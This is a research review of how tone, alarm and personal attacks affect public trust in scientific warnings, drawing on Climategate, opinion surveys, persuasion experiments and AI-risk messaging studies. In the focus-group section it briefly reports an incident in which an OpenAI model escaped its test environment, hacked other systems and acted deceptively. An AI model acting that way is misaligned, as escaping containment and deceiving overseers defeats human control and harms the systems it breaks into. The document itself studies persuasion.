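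The fifth category includes both personal attacks and complaints about models and data that a fair critic might make, but Coan and colleagues also separated the two. Starting in about 2005, the think tanks moved from questioning the science to accusing scientists, campaigners, journalists and politicians of alarmism, bias, hypocrisy and corruption. Among 14 think tanks with funding records, those that depended most on ten large conservative donors made more claims in the fifth category, though 14 cases cannot show that the donors asked for them.

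The attacks are even more common on social media. In *Hierarchical machine learning models can identify stimuli of climate change misinformation*, Rojas, Algra-Maschio and colleagues (2024) applied an updated model to five million tweets from six months of 2022. More than half of the contrarian claims attacked people or groups involved with climate change, according to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts such claims. John Cook, who founded the website, worked on both studies.

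The accusations were most frequent when the warning was gaining support or its advocates were in trouble. They first peaked in 2006 and 2007, when Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* won an Academy Award and Gore and the IPCC shared the Nobel Peace Prize. This fits Campanario and Martin's suggestion that dissenters attract abuse once they seem threatening. The highest peak came in the months after November 2009.

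### The emails from East Anglia

In November 2009 somebody broke into a server at the University of East Anglia in England and posted more than a thousand emails and other documents online. They came from the Climatic Research Unit, which compiles one of the main records of global temperature. World leaders were about to meet in Copenhagen to negotiate a climate treaty. Critics called the affair "Climategate".

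In the most famous email, Phil Jones, the unit's director, told the American climate scientist Michael Mann and others that he had used a "trick" to "hide the decline" in a graph. The decline was in temperatures inferred from certain tree rings, which stopped matching thermometer readings after about 1960. Jones had replaced the later tree-ring values with thermometer readings, which showed warming. Many readers took the email to mean that temperatures were falling and that scientists had concealed it.

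Other emails were harder to excuse. Critics had repeatedly asked the unit for its data, and Jones wrote in 2005 that he would rather delete a file than send it to anyone. In 2008, after a request under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, he asked colleagues to delete emails about an IPCC report. He also wrote that he and a colleague would keep two papers he thought poor out of the next IPCC report, but the report cited both. Santer told Jones that he was tempted to beat up a sceptical climatologist.

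Several inquiries cleared the scientists of fraud. According to Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists*, they found no support for the main accusations and nothing to undermine the IPCC's conclusion that people are warming the planet. Pennsylvania State University cleared Mann on all four charges it considered. The fullest British review, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, found no reason to doubt the scientists' honesty. Its members also downloaded public temperature data and produced their own warming trend within two days, so the unit could not have been hiding the evidence that mattered.

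But Russell's panel found that the scientists and the university had consistently failed to be open enough, and that Jones's graph was misleading because nothing on it explained the substitution. Britain's information regulator concluded that the university had mishandled a request for information, though it was too late to prosecute anyone. The inquiries therefore upheld some of the criticism of the scientists' conduct but rejected the criticism of their findings.

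### What the surveys measured

The best measurements come from Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2012), who surveyed 2,164 American adults in autumn 2008 and another 1,001 around the new year of 2010, about a month after the emails reached the mainstream news. Their paper, *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, also reports a survey from May 2011. Belief, worry and trust had fallen by the second survey and only partly recovered by the third.

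| Share of American adults | Autumn 2008 | New year 2010 | May 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think global warming is happening | 71% | 57% | 64% |
| Think humans are the main cause | 57% | 47% | 47% |
| Are somewhat or very worried | 63% | 50% | 52% |
| Trust scientists as a source on the subject | 83% | 74% | 76% |

Only 29 percent of Americans said they had heard of the emails, and about a quarter of all adults had followed the story even a little. Among these followers, 53 percent said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists, 43 percent reported no change and 5 percent trusted them more. Forty-seven percent became more certain that global warming was not happening, 41 percent were unaffected and 11 percent became more certain that it was. Overall, about one in eight adults said the emails had lowered their trust, and about as many said the emails had strengthened their disbelief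 in global warming.

Among people who followed the story, 80 percent of conservatives said they trusted scientists less, compared with 9 percent of liberals. An individualistic outlook, which usually goes with dislike of government intervention, predicted the loss of trust even better than conservatism did. Only about 240 people answered these questions, so the percentages could be off by six points either way, which is too little to explain the 71-point gap.

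These figures probably exaggerate the emails' effect. People are poor judges of why they hold an opinion, and someone who had never trusted climate scientists could easily say the scandal lowered their trust. Polls had also begun to show falling belief in the spring of 2009, months before the leak. Leiserowitz and colleagues think the emails deepened a decline that also had other causes, including a recession, less news coverage and perhaps an unusually cold December.

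In June 2010 only about a third of Americans recalled hearing something about the affair, and 71 percent of those could give no details, according to Stanford University. Belief in warming later recovered further, and in a 2012 Associated Press poll 78 percent of Americans thought temperatures were rising. Legal Planet's *Attitudes Toward Climate Change and Environmental Science* (2012) points out that the biggest increase in belief was among people who distrusted what scientists say about the environment.

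### Erring on the side of least drama

Climate scientists, whose opponents accused them of alarmism, may in fact have been too cautious in their forecasts. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that scientists err "on the side of least drama", demanding more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. In their clearest example, the IPCC predicted in 2001 that the sea would rise by an average of less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006.

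The IPCC's 2007 report forecast a further rise in sea level of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. By then, parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the models had predicted. The IPCC had no reliable way to calculate how ice flow would change, so it assumed the flow would stay roughly constant and said so in a caveat. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres. The next IPCC assessment, in 2013, raised the top of its range to nearly a metre.

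Scientists who do sound dramatic can be attacked for it. In January 1992 NASA researchers measured high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole might open that spring. The late winter was warmer than they expected, so the cloud particles that the ozone-destroying reactions need did not form, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons. A spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011, after a long cold spell, a hole did open over the Arctic.

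Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the ones the IPCC published. He thought they held back to protect their credibility. Outside attacks cannot fully explain this caution, since palaeontologists were also slow to accept that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, and no industry was pressing them to doubt it. Brysse and colleagues think the cause lies in scientists' own values. Merton's norm of organised scepticism leads them to doubt new claims, and they also value calm, so a conclusion that would frighten people feels unscientific to them.

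The argument has weaknesses, some of which its authors admit. They had few forecasts to check. The IPCC's first report predicted too much warming and too fast a rise in sea level, but its later temperature forecasts were about right. Its statements about future hurricanes were slightly stronger than those of a later expert review. The 2007 report also overstated the threat to Himalayan glaciers, in a well-known error, by claiming they could melt by 2035.

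Several scientists who wrote the ice forecast said it was their best judgment given the information they had. Openly leaving out a number that nobody can calculate differs from choosing a low one, but a reader who sees only the final range gets the same impression. Alexis Berg, a climate researcher at Harvard, rejected a more general version of the argument in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*. Berg said that scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

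The evidence that climate scientists have been too cautious is therefore good for ice and sea level but poor for temperature. Where they have been too cautious, this is a problem for advocates of restraint, because the calm that preserves a scientist's standing among colleagues can keep the worst plausible outcomes out of the reports that governments read. Yet campaigners who ignored this restraint often did worse. Since the 1970s, public predictions of climate catastrophe have typically set it about 20 years ahead, and many of those dates have passed.

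### Party leaders, the economy and the weather

The scientists' lapses and caution may not have mattered much to the general public. To find out what drove public concern about climate change, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, combined 74 surveys with 84,086 respondents into a quarterly index of American concern from 2002 to 2010. They then compared changes in the index with changes in several possible causes, including extreme weather, scientific information, news coverage, campaigning, the economy, and what party leaders said and did.

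Party leaders had the largest effect on concern about climate change. Concern rose when Democrats in Congress issued statements calling for action, and fell when Republicans voted against environmental bills. The economy had the second-largest effect. Extreme weather and new research in scientific journals had no effect, though major reports and articles in popular science magazines had a small one. News coverage also affected concern, but it mostly followed what politicians and campaigners were saying.

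Most of the fall in concern happened before the public first read Jones's emails, which makes it hard to blame the emails for the decline. According to the Ohio State University summary of the study, *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012), the index stood between 41 and 45 until 2005 and climbed to about 53 in 2007, when prominent Republicans such as John McCain supported climate legislation. It had dropped below 45 by the end of 2008, almost a year before the leak. It rose briefly in 2009, while the House of Representatives was debating a climate bill, then returned to its old level and stayed there.

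Nine years contain only 36 quarters, which is not much data for separating causes that often rose and fell together. When Brulle and colleagues added the previous quarter's concern to their model as a check, none of the causes remained statistically significant. They argue, citing the statistical literature, that the check is unsuitable for such data. If it is suitable, their ranking of causes is provisional.

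Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, assembled nearly 200 polls and measured how often party leaders' positions appeared in the news. They found that Republicans became more sceptical in reaction to Democrats who called for action. They also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans, some of whom read a statement about the scientific consensus together with a cue from a politician. Big Think reports that the results supported the same conclusion. In the polling data, politicians' statements came before changes in opinion, and changes in opinion did not predict the statements, so the politicians were apparently not just following their voters.

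This and the finding that Democratic statements raised concern could both be true, despite the apparent conflict, if the statements worried Democrats and independents more than they put off Republicans. However, the two studies measured different things.

In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of doubt about global warming among American conservatives, but made no difference to their doubts about evolution. If conservatives simply disliked scientists, we would expect both doubts to follow the same pattern. They evidently learned to doubt global warming from political argument.

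These studies are the best evidence so far for the view that conduct is secondary. They also show that a warning can become less persuasive because of who supports it, even when nobody behaves badly. Gore did more than almost anybody to publicise climate change, but he was a former Democratic vice president, and in the 2010 survey only 47 percent of Americans trusted him on it. Even after a polite speech by Gore, a Republican could conclude that climate change was a Democratic issue.

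None of the studies measured how scientists behaved, however, so they cannot rule out some effect of conduct. They may also underestimate scientists' influence, because Democratic politicians presumably got the warning from scientists, and any effect of their passing it on would count as the politicians' influence in a statistical model.

### Trust in 68 countries

American patterns of trust in scientists may not apply elsewhere. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people conducted between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average was low. In most countries the researchers found no credible link between political outlook and trust. Conservatives trusted scientists less in the United States and several other Western countries,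 while people on the right trusted them more in parts of Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa. The researchers suggest that what political leaders say about scientists may explain these differences better than ideology does.

People rated scientists' competence highest, at 4.02, and their openness lowest, at 3.33. Only 42 percent thought that scientists pay attention to other people's views. These answers are about scientists in general, and most respondents had probably never heard of the East Anglia emails, but Russell's panel also found openness lacking. Respondents did not seem to want scientists to keep out of politics, since 83 percent wanted them to communicate with the public and only 23 percent disagreed that they should advocate particular policies. People's opinions of advocacy in general may not predict how they react to a real advocate, which experiments can test.

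*Gaps in public trust between scientists and climate scientists* (Ghasemi, Cologna and colleagues, 2025) used the same survey and found that people trusted climate scientists slightly less than scientists in general. Trust in climate scientists averaged 3.50, and the effect size of the difference was only 0.12. It was lower than trust in scientists in general in 43 countries, higher in six and about the same in 19. The gap tended to be wider among people on the right.

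Part of the gap may arise because the survey measured trust in scientists with twelve questions and trust in climate scientists with only one. The survey was also almost entirely online and overrepresented educated people in some countries. Even so, after three decades of accusations and one real scandal, most people's trust in climate scientists was moderately high. We cannot tell from a single survey how much higher it might have been without them.

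### Scientists under attack

Climate scientists who behaved well were also attacked. Stephen Schneider, a prominent American climatologist, once said that scientists speaking in public must tell the whole truth, including all their doubts, but are tempted to offer "scary scenarios" and say little about those doubts to get attention. He said that each scientist must balance being effective with being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both." Critics have for years quoted his unusually frank remark about scary scenarios as proof that he recommended exaggeration, usually leaving out the last sentence.

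The attacks also affected scientists who were not their targets. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, said that industry had "absolutely vilified" Santer, and that this made the scientists who wrote later reports much more cautious. Personal attacks can therefore weaken a warning without persuading any readers, by changing what other scientists are willing to write. Experiments that show people an accusation and then ask for their opinion would miss this effect.

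After the leak, Jones, Mann and other scientists received death threats, and Jones said that he had considered suicide several times. Senator James Inhofe called for criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists. Researchers in this position would understandably treat a request for data as an attempt to harm them, and some of the requests probably were. But refusing made the harm worse. Critics could tell the public that the scientists had something to hide, without having to find a real mistake in the data, and could later produce emails that seemed to prove it.

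The insults in the emails were fairly ordinary. Mitroff had heard leading Moon scientists insult their colleagues decades earlier, and most large collections of private messages would contain something similar. These emails were unusual because somebody had a reason to steal them and an audience ready to read them. That supports the third view's prediction that secrecy damages credibility only when opponents have the means and motive to expose it. Anyone whose warning threatens a large industry can expect such opponents.

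The unit released nearly all of its remaining station data in 2011, after the information regulator ruled against the university. That year the physicist Richard Muller, who had publicly condemned the "hide the decline" graph, finished his own analysis of land temperatures, partly funded by a foundation linked to the oil billionaire Charles Koch. He found nearly the same warming as the East Anglia scientists had. Muller accepted their temperature findings but did not withdraw his criticism of their conduct.

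## Experiments on tone: does aggressive or alarming language persuade?

Historical cases seldom show the effect of tone alone, because much else happens at the same time. An experimenter can change only the wording of an argument and randomly assign readers to each version. If the groups then respond differently, the wording is probably the reason.

Researchers have tested several kinds of tone separately. Aggressive language is hostile to an opponent, and enthusiastic language praises a finding or a technology. Alarming language stresses a danger, and psychologists call a message that uses it a fear appeal. A speaker can describe a catastrophe politely or be rude about something harmless, so we cannot learn from experiments on rudeness whether alarm persuades people.

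### Aggression

In *Hot topics in science communication*, König and Jucks (2019), psychologists at the University of Münster, showed people a video of a scientific debate, which they made in four versions. They introduced one of the debaters as either a scientist or a lobbyist, and had him speak either neutrally or aggressively. For example, "methodological mistakes" in the neutral version became "really dumb methodological mistakes" in the aggressive one.

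Viewers trusted the aggressive speaker less, found his information less credible, and felt they had learned less. They trusted the lobbyist less than the scientist but found the lobbyist's information just as credible. This is odd, because a speaker's financial interest is usually a better reason to doubt a claim than aggressive language such as the word "dumb".

Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues (2021), in *Keep Calm in Heated Debates*, measured people's opinions as well as credibility, since people can find a claim less credible without rejecting it. They asked 222 trainee teachers to read a newspaper article in which two education researchers argued over a fictitious computer program for learning vocabulary. The article had two versions with the same arguments, but in one the researchers were rude to each other. For example, "replied" in the neutral version became "retorted aggressively"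 in the rude one.

Readers of the rude version thought less of both researchers. The effect size (d) was 0.27 for expertise, 0.65 for integrity and 0.76 for benevolence, so rudeness hurt the researchers' perceived character much more than their perceived competence. Readers were also much more likely to think the quarrel was personal. But they were about as willing to use the program as readers of the neutral version, rating it 62 out of 100 compared with 63. They also considered educational research just as useful in the classroom.

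The rude article slightly damaged the reputation of the whole field. Tkotz and colleagues asked readers how well eight statements, four of them based on Merton's norms, described educational scientists. Readers of the rude version were less likely to say that these scientists practise organised scepticism, perhaps because the debaters seemed to attack each other instead of examining their own evidence. Their answers to the other seven statements were about the same as other readers'.

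The experiment was large enough to detect a medium effect on opinion but could have missed a small one. Both debaters were also equally rude, so readers could not side with the politer one. The result may not hold in politics. Tkotz and colleagues cite a study by Nau and Stewart in which people agreed less with verbally aggressive political speakers.

Aggressive language may reduce trust even when it is meant to be funny. In *Examining the Use of Aggressive Satirical Humor on Perceptions of Trustworthiness*, Yeo, Freiling and colleagues (2025) played 723 people an audio clip of a scientist discussing a new kind of geothermal energy, with gentle satire, harsh satire or none. Listeners thought the scientist was more aggressive in the satirical versions, and those who heard more aggression trusted the scientist less. The link between perceived aggression and trust is only a correlation, and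 people who already disliked the scientist may have been quicker to hear aggression. The University of Utah calls the results a paradox in its account of the study, because satire can also amuse and engage an audience.

According to SciCommBites' *Scientists behaving badly*, one study found that people who read news stories about scientists disagreeing trusted scientists less than people who read about them agreeing, and it didn't matter whether the disagreement was civil or acrimonious. Tkotz and colleagues could not have detected this effect of disagreement, because their debaters disagreed in both versions. If the finding is right, a scientist who politely contradicts colleagues about a danger may still reduce public trust in all of them.

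These experiments measured how onlookers react, but the restraint view depends more on how the opponent reacts. Politeness seems to improve the opponent's response. King's College London reports a study of political arguments in which an AI system wrote counterarguments to people's opinions. Respectful counterarguments that showed a willingness to compromise doubled the chance of a high-quality reply, meaning one that gave reasons and avoided toxic language and partisan attacks. Critch's advice to be nice to opponents assumes a similar effect, although the study did not involve experts whose field was being criticized.

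### Enthusiasm

König and Jucks expected enthusiasm to help a speaker, particularly a scientist. In *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information* (2019), 270 German students read a forum post about combining brain scans with AI. The enthusiastic version gave the same information as the neutral one but added remarks such as "simply groundbreaking". In *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility* (2020), another 242 students read a post recommending a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The positive version called the supporting study "magnificent" and "first-class".

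Both attempts backfired. Readers found the enthusiastic writer more manipulative and his information less credible. The table gives effect sizes, some calculated for this report from the published averages and spreads. A minus sign means the rude, positive or enthusiastic version scored lower than the neutral one, and an asterisk marks a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

| Experiment | Expertise | Integrity | Benevolence | Message credibility | Agreement with the claim |
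|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude debate (Tkotz and colleagues) | −0.27 | −0.65 | −0.76 | not measured | −0.04* |
| Praise for a drug study (König and Jucks, 2020) | −0.19* | −0.43 | −0.32 | −0.43 | +0.11* |
| Enthusiasm for brain scans (König and Jucks, 2019) | −0.50 | −0.26 | −0.32 | −0.55 | not measured |

The students who read the gushing praise of the drug study found the post less believable, but were no less likely to agree that the drug worked. Readers can object to how a claim is promoted and still suspect that it is true.

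In the 2019 experiment, enthusiasm lowered ratings of integrity and benevolence only when the writer was a scientist. König and Jucks suggest that people expect scientists to be objective and lobbyists to promote things. But in the 2020 experiment the writer's profession made no difference, so scientists may not be judged more harshly than others for their tone.

Every experiment in the table comes from the University of Münster, and Jucks worked on all of them. All the participants were German students. König and Jucks point out that public debate in Germany tends to aim at consensus, while Americans are more used to open confrontation, so Americans might object less to strong language.

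### Advocacy

Scientists who warn of a danger often also say what governments should do about it. In *Does engagement in advocacy hurt the credibility of scientists?*, Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested whether doing so reduces their credibility with the public. They showed more than a thousand Americans one of six versions of a statement by a fictional climate scientist. The versions ranged from a plain report of a finding to a call for a specific policy.

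The scientist's credibility was about equally high after five of the six statements. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Calling for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations did not lower it, so readers apparently objected to the nuclear policy rather than to advocacy in general. Trust in climate scientists as a group was about the same whichever statement people read. The experiment measured only the public's reaction, so Martin's observation that campaigning scientists lose standing among their colleagues could still be true.

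### Fear and hope in warnings about AI

An Oxford master's student, who posted the results online as Johanna, tested how 1,200 Americans responded to articles about AI risk that differed in tone. Lightspeed Grants, which has also funded other work on AI risk, helped pay for the participants. Three groups each read a different article saying that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The first article described only the dangers, the second was more hopeful and described promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. A fourth group served as the control.

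The frightening article raised people's estimate of the risk the most. Nine percent of its readers gave existential risk from AI the highest rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group, and they were only a third as likely as the control group to give it the lowest. Readers also found this article less credible than the others, which partly offset the effect of the fear, so the result gives some support to both the alarm and restraint views.

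All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. An automatically generated summary of the study omitted this and reported that hope "creates greater support for AI regulation". People who felt more fear tended to favour regulation more. The hopeful article may have made up for causing less fear by persuading readers that regulation would work.

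Fear had a clearer advantage when Johanna asked about a six-month pause in some AI development. The frightening article increased support the most, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to want a pause. This makes sense, because someone who thinks that others are already solving the problem has less reason to stop the work. Campaigners who want a halt might therefore do best with a different message from those who want regulation.

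Johanna asked readers to be cautious about the results because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each emotion, and a reader from the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, pointed out that some other difference between the articles might explain the results.

### Jobs, children and extinction

The Seismic Foundation wants the public to demand rules for AI, but its researchers think talk of extinction is a poor way to achieve this. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they cannot connect with their own lives. The foundation worked with the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

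An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four messages was the most compelling and which was the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

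This method forces people to rank the messages, so one theme must come last even if all of them are persuasive. It also measures which messages people prefer, not whether a message changes their minds. Someone who already fears losing their job may choose the message about jobs without learning anything from it. The favourite theme also may not lead to political action, since people in the foundation's focus groups cared deeply about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

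Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a possible counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion although no such war had happened. They reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many could remember bombed cities. If they are right, people can respond to a warning of mass death when they have something real to compare it with.

Focus groups run by the research firm Engagious in the summer of 2026 suggest the same thing. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing.

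The first-round script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, to support its warning of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, details emerged of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the references to the executives with an account of the incident, and people stopped dismissing the warning as far-fetched. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

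Along with the change in script, Engagious dropped the unpopular argument that AI makes people dumber and added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Engagious does not report how many people took part or who paid for the research. The opposing script, which promised great benefits from AI, contained arguments that Engagious itself calls weak, so the tests also do not show how persuasive the warning would be against a strong reply.

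In the first round, people had supported all six proposed safety measures, including government testing, a "kill switch" and compulsory reporting of incidents, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Campaigners who want only those measures may not need to persuade anyone that AI could cause human extinction. Conservatives, however, preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

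### Articles about catastrophe

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that it "thinks", affects readers' opinions. The researchers recruited Americans online and excluded anyone who failed a reading comprehension test. Of the rest, 718 read ordinary articles about AI, with or without such language. The language made little or no difference to their opinions.

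Another 97 people read what Hou and colleagues called the "Doomsday" packet, excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. The researchers used it to check that a single reading could change opinions at all, and it did. Afterwards, people had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The researchers calculated Bayes factors, which here show how much more likely the answers were if opinions had changed than if they had not. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for the answers about society and about 37 for those about safety testing.

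These figures show how sure we can be that the answers changed, not how large the change was. The evidence about safety testing is also weaker than the Bayes factor suggests, because people answered different questions on the subject before and after reading. If the second set of questions invited more doubt, the answers would have changed even if opinions had not. The question about society was the same both times.

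The packet had no clear effect on whether people thought humans might lose control of AI, the central fear in most arguments about existential risk. The questions changed here too, which could have hidden an effect. But the packet also covered more familiar harms, and readers may have formed a worse opinion of AI without accepting the packet's most extreme claim.

### The Harvard event

In March 2026 Nate Soares, who argues for speaking plainly about extinction, gave a talk at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, for about 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), so Soares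 helped judge the effect of his own talk.

About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. For the main question, respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent.

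The rise in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from one range (40 to 60 percent) to the next (60 to 80 percent). The average answer rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

We can still be fairly sure that answers rose overall. If people had simply been unsure which range to pick, about as many would have moved down as up, but 29 moved up and only 6 moved down. The harder question is what these people would have answered an hour later if they had not heard the talk. Kestin and Soares had no control group to tell them, which leaves several other explanations:

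- The first survey may have started people thinking. Someone who has just had to put a number on human extinction might give a higher one an hour later without hearing any argument.
- People may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard. The survey was anonymous, which would reduce the pressure but not remove it.
- People who were not convinced may have left early or ignored the second survey. Forty people answered only the first one.

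To help test the first explanation, the organisers could have sent a random half of the audience, as a control group, to a talk on some other aspect of AI, then asked everybody the same questions. To deal with the pressure to agree, they could have asked again a month later, which would also have shown whether the change lasted. But neither step would have shown whether Soares's bluntness helped, because nobody heard a milder version of the talk.

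The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate of the risk was 50 percent, compared with the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. People who attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are presumably more open to its argument than most.

The talk seemed to have the most effect on newcomers. Of the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts better appreciated the counterarguments, such as the idea that AI systems trained on human writing may understand human values. But only two experts changed their answers, so the shift may not need an explanation. A simpler explanation for the difference between the groups is that more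 of the talk was new to the newcomers. Other researchers have tested arguments directly on machine-learning specialists, who are a better guide to expert opinion than ten volunteers at a talk.

### Facts and trust

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) had the control group that the Harvard study lacked. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon and Cornell universities, study conspiracy theories, not AI risk. In two experiments, a total of 2,193 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, and most then discussed it with an AI chatbot that argued against it. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with only 1.4 points among people who chatted about something else, such as cats and dogs, so the arguments must have caused most of the fall.

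In the first experiment, Costello and colleagues tried to find out why the conversations worked by changing one feature at a time and measuring how far belief fell.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| People knew the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented to people as a debate | 11.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
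| Chatbot's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the chatbot relied on stories, analogies and appeals to emotion, which were much less persuasive. The experiment could not reliably detect smaller differences, so being open about the aim of persuading people may also have weakened the effect somewhat.

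When Costello and colleagues also asked people to explain their reactions, those whose belief had fallen mostly credited the facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned the chatbot's expertise or trustworthiness. The comparison between versions supports these explanations. Trust still had some effect, since belief fell further among people who already trusted AI, and some people who did not change their minds complained that the chatbot was biased.

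Calling a conversation a debate is much milder than insulting someone, so this study does not show that rudeness is harmless. The chatbot also had an easier job than someone warning about a new technology. It could cite plenty of evidence against theories about the Moon landing or the attacks of 11 September 2001, whereas nobody can cite a past case of AI wiping out a civilisation. The Hugging Face incident may have had such an effect on the focus groups because it gave people an actual event to consider.

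### Small effects and short follow-ups

Rude or gushing language generally made people think less of the speaker, but it had no clear effect on whether they agreed with the claim in the two experiments that measured both. Frightening content tended to change what people believed, though usually not by much. Details that made a claim more plausible, such as a real incident or a policy that might work, seem to have persuaded people more than changes in style did.

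The experiments may miss some of the benefits of alarm, because the researchers asked every participant to read or listen to the message. Outside a laboratory, a stark or rude warning may reach people who would ignore a careful one, and so spread the message further even if each reader finds it less credible.

These experiments may also miss some of the harm that rudeness does. A colleague who has put up with a scientist's rudeness at conferences might avoid that scientist's work for the next ten years, but someone who encounters one rude scientist in an experiment has no reason to. Hou and colleagues warn that wording with no visible effect after one reading could matter after years of exposure.

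Nearly all of these studies measured opinions within minutes of the message, so we do not know how long most of the effects last. The best evidence that a change can last comes from an earlier experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which belief in conspiracies was still lower two months later. Nobody has shown that fear of AI lasts as long after a single article or talk.

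## Personal attacks: their measured effect and their use in the AI dispute

In the experiments on tone, rudeness mostly harmed the reputation of the person who was rude. Someone who makes a personal attack is trying to harm another person's reputation so that people believe them less. The attack doesn't have to be rude. For example, a journalist can question a scientist's motives by mentioning that a drug company paid for the research.

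### Six ways to criticise a claim

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared attacks on scientists with attacks on their evidence. The first experiment had 439 American students and the second had 199 adults from 39 states. Each person read 12 scientific claims, six alone and six with an added sentence of criticism, along with 12 other items meant to disguise the study's purpose. The researchers made up the claims or chose obscure ones so that nobody would already have a firm opinion.

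In one claim, a Dr Martinez said that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. The extra sentence gave one of six criticisms:

- Martinez had no control group to compare with the people who used the powder.
- An ethics committee found that he had made up some of the data in this research.
- The committee found that he had made up data in an earlier paper.
- The manufacturer had paid him as a consultant for more than eight years.
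- His degree came from a university known for very low standards.
- Many researchers in his field thought he was sloppy.

People rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). The researchers told them to judge whether the claim was true and ignore their opinion of the scientist. Some claims were more plausible than others, so the researchers took each claim's average rating when it appeared alone and subtracted a reader's rating after the criticism. One claim averaged 3.03 alone, so a reader who rated it 4 after learning that the scientist was sloppy got a difference score of 3.03 − 4 = −0.97, a shift of almost one point against the claim.

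The table gives the average difference scores, with effect sizes (d) in brackets. An asterisk marks a score too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the evidence | −0.63 (0.44) | −0.57 (0.39) |
| Made up data in this research | −0.70 (0.51) | −0.67 (0.50) |
| Made up data in an earlier paper | −0.79 (0.58) | −0.93 (0.65) |
| Conflict of interest | −0.59 (0.41) | −0.83 (0.58) |
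| Weak degree | −0.07* (0.05) | −0.07* (0.06) |
| Sloppy reputation | −0.15* (0.11) | −0.12* (0.08) |

The first four criticisms did moderate damage. Among the adults, a conflict of interest seems to have done more damage than a flaw in the evidence, but the differences between these four were not statistically significant in either experiment. The two attacks on competence had almost no effect.

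Barnes and colleagues had expected the criticisms of the data to do the most damage. They were also surprised that made-up data did no more harm than a missing control group, even though invented results are much weaker evidence than uncontrolled ones. They suggest that one attack may destroy most of a reader's trust in a stranger, so a second has little further effect. They also suggest that attacks on integrity and goodwill do more damage than attacks on ability. In the Münster experiment with trainee teachers, rudeness similarly hurt the debaters' perceived character more than their perceived expertise.

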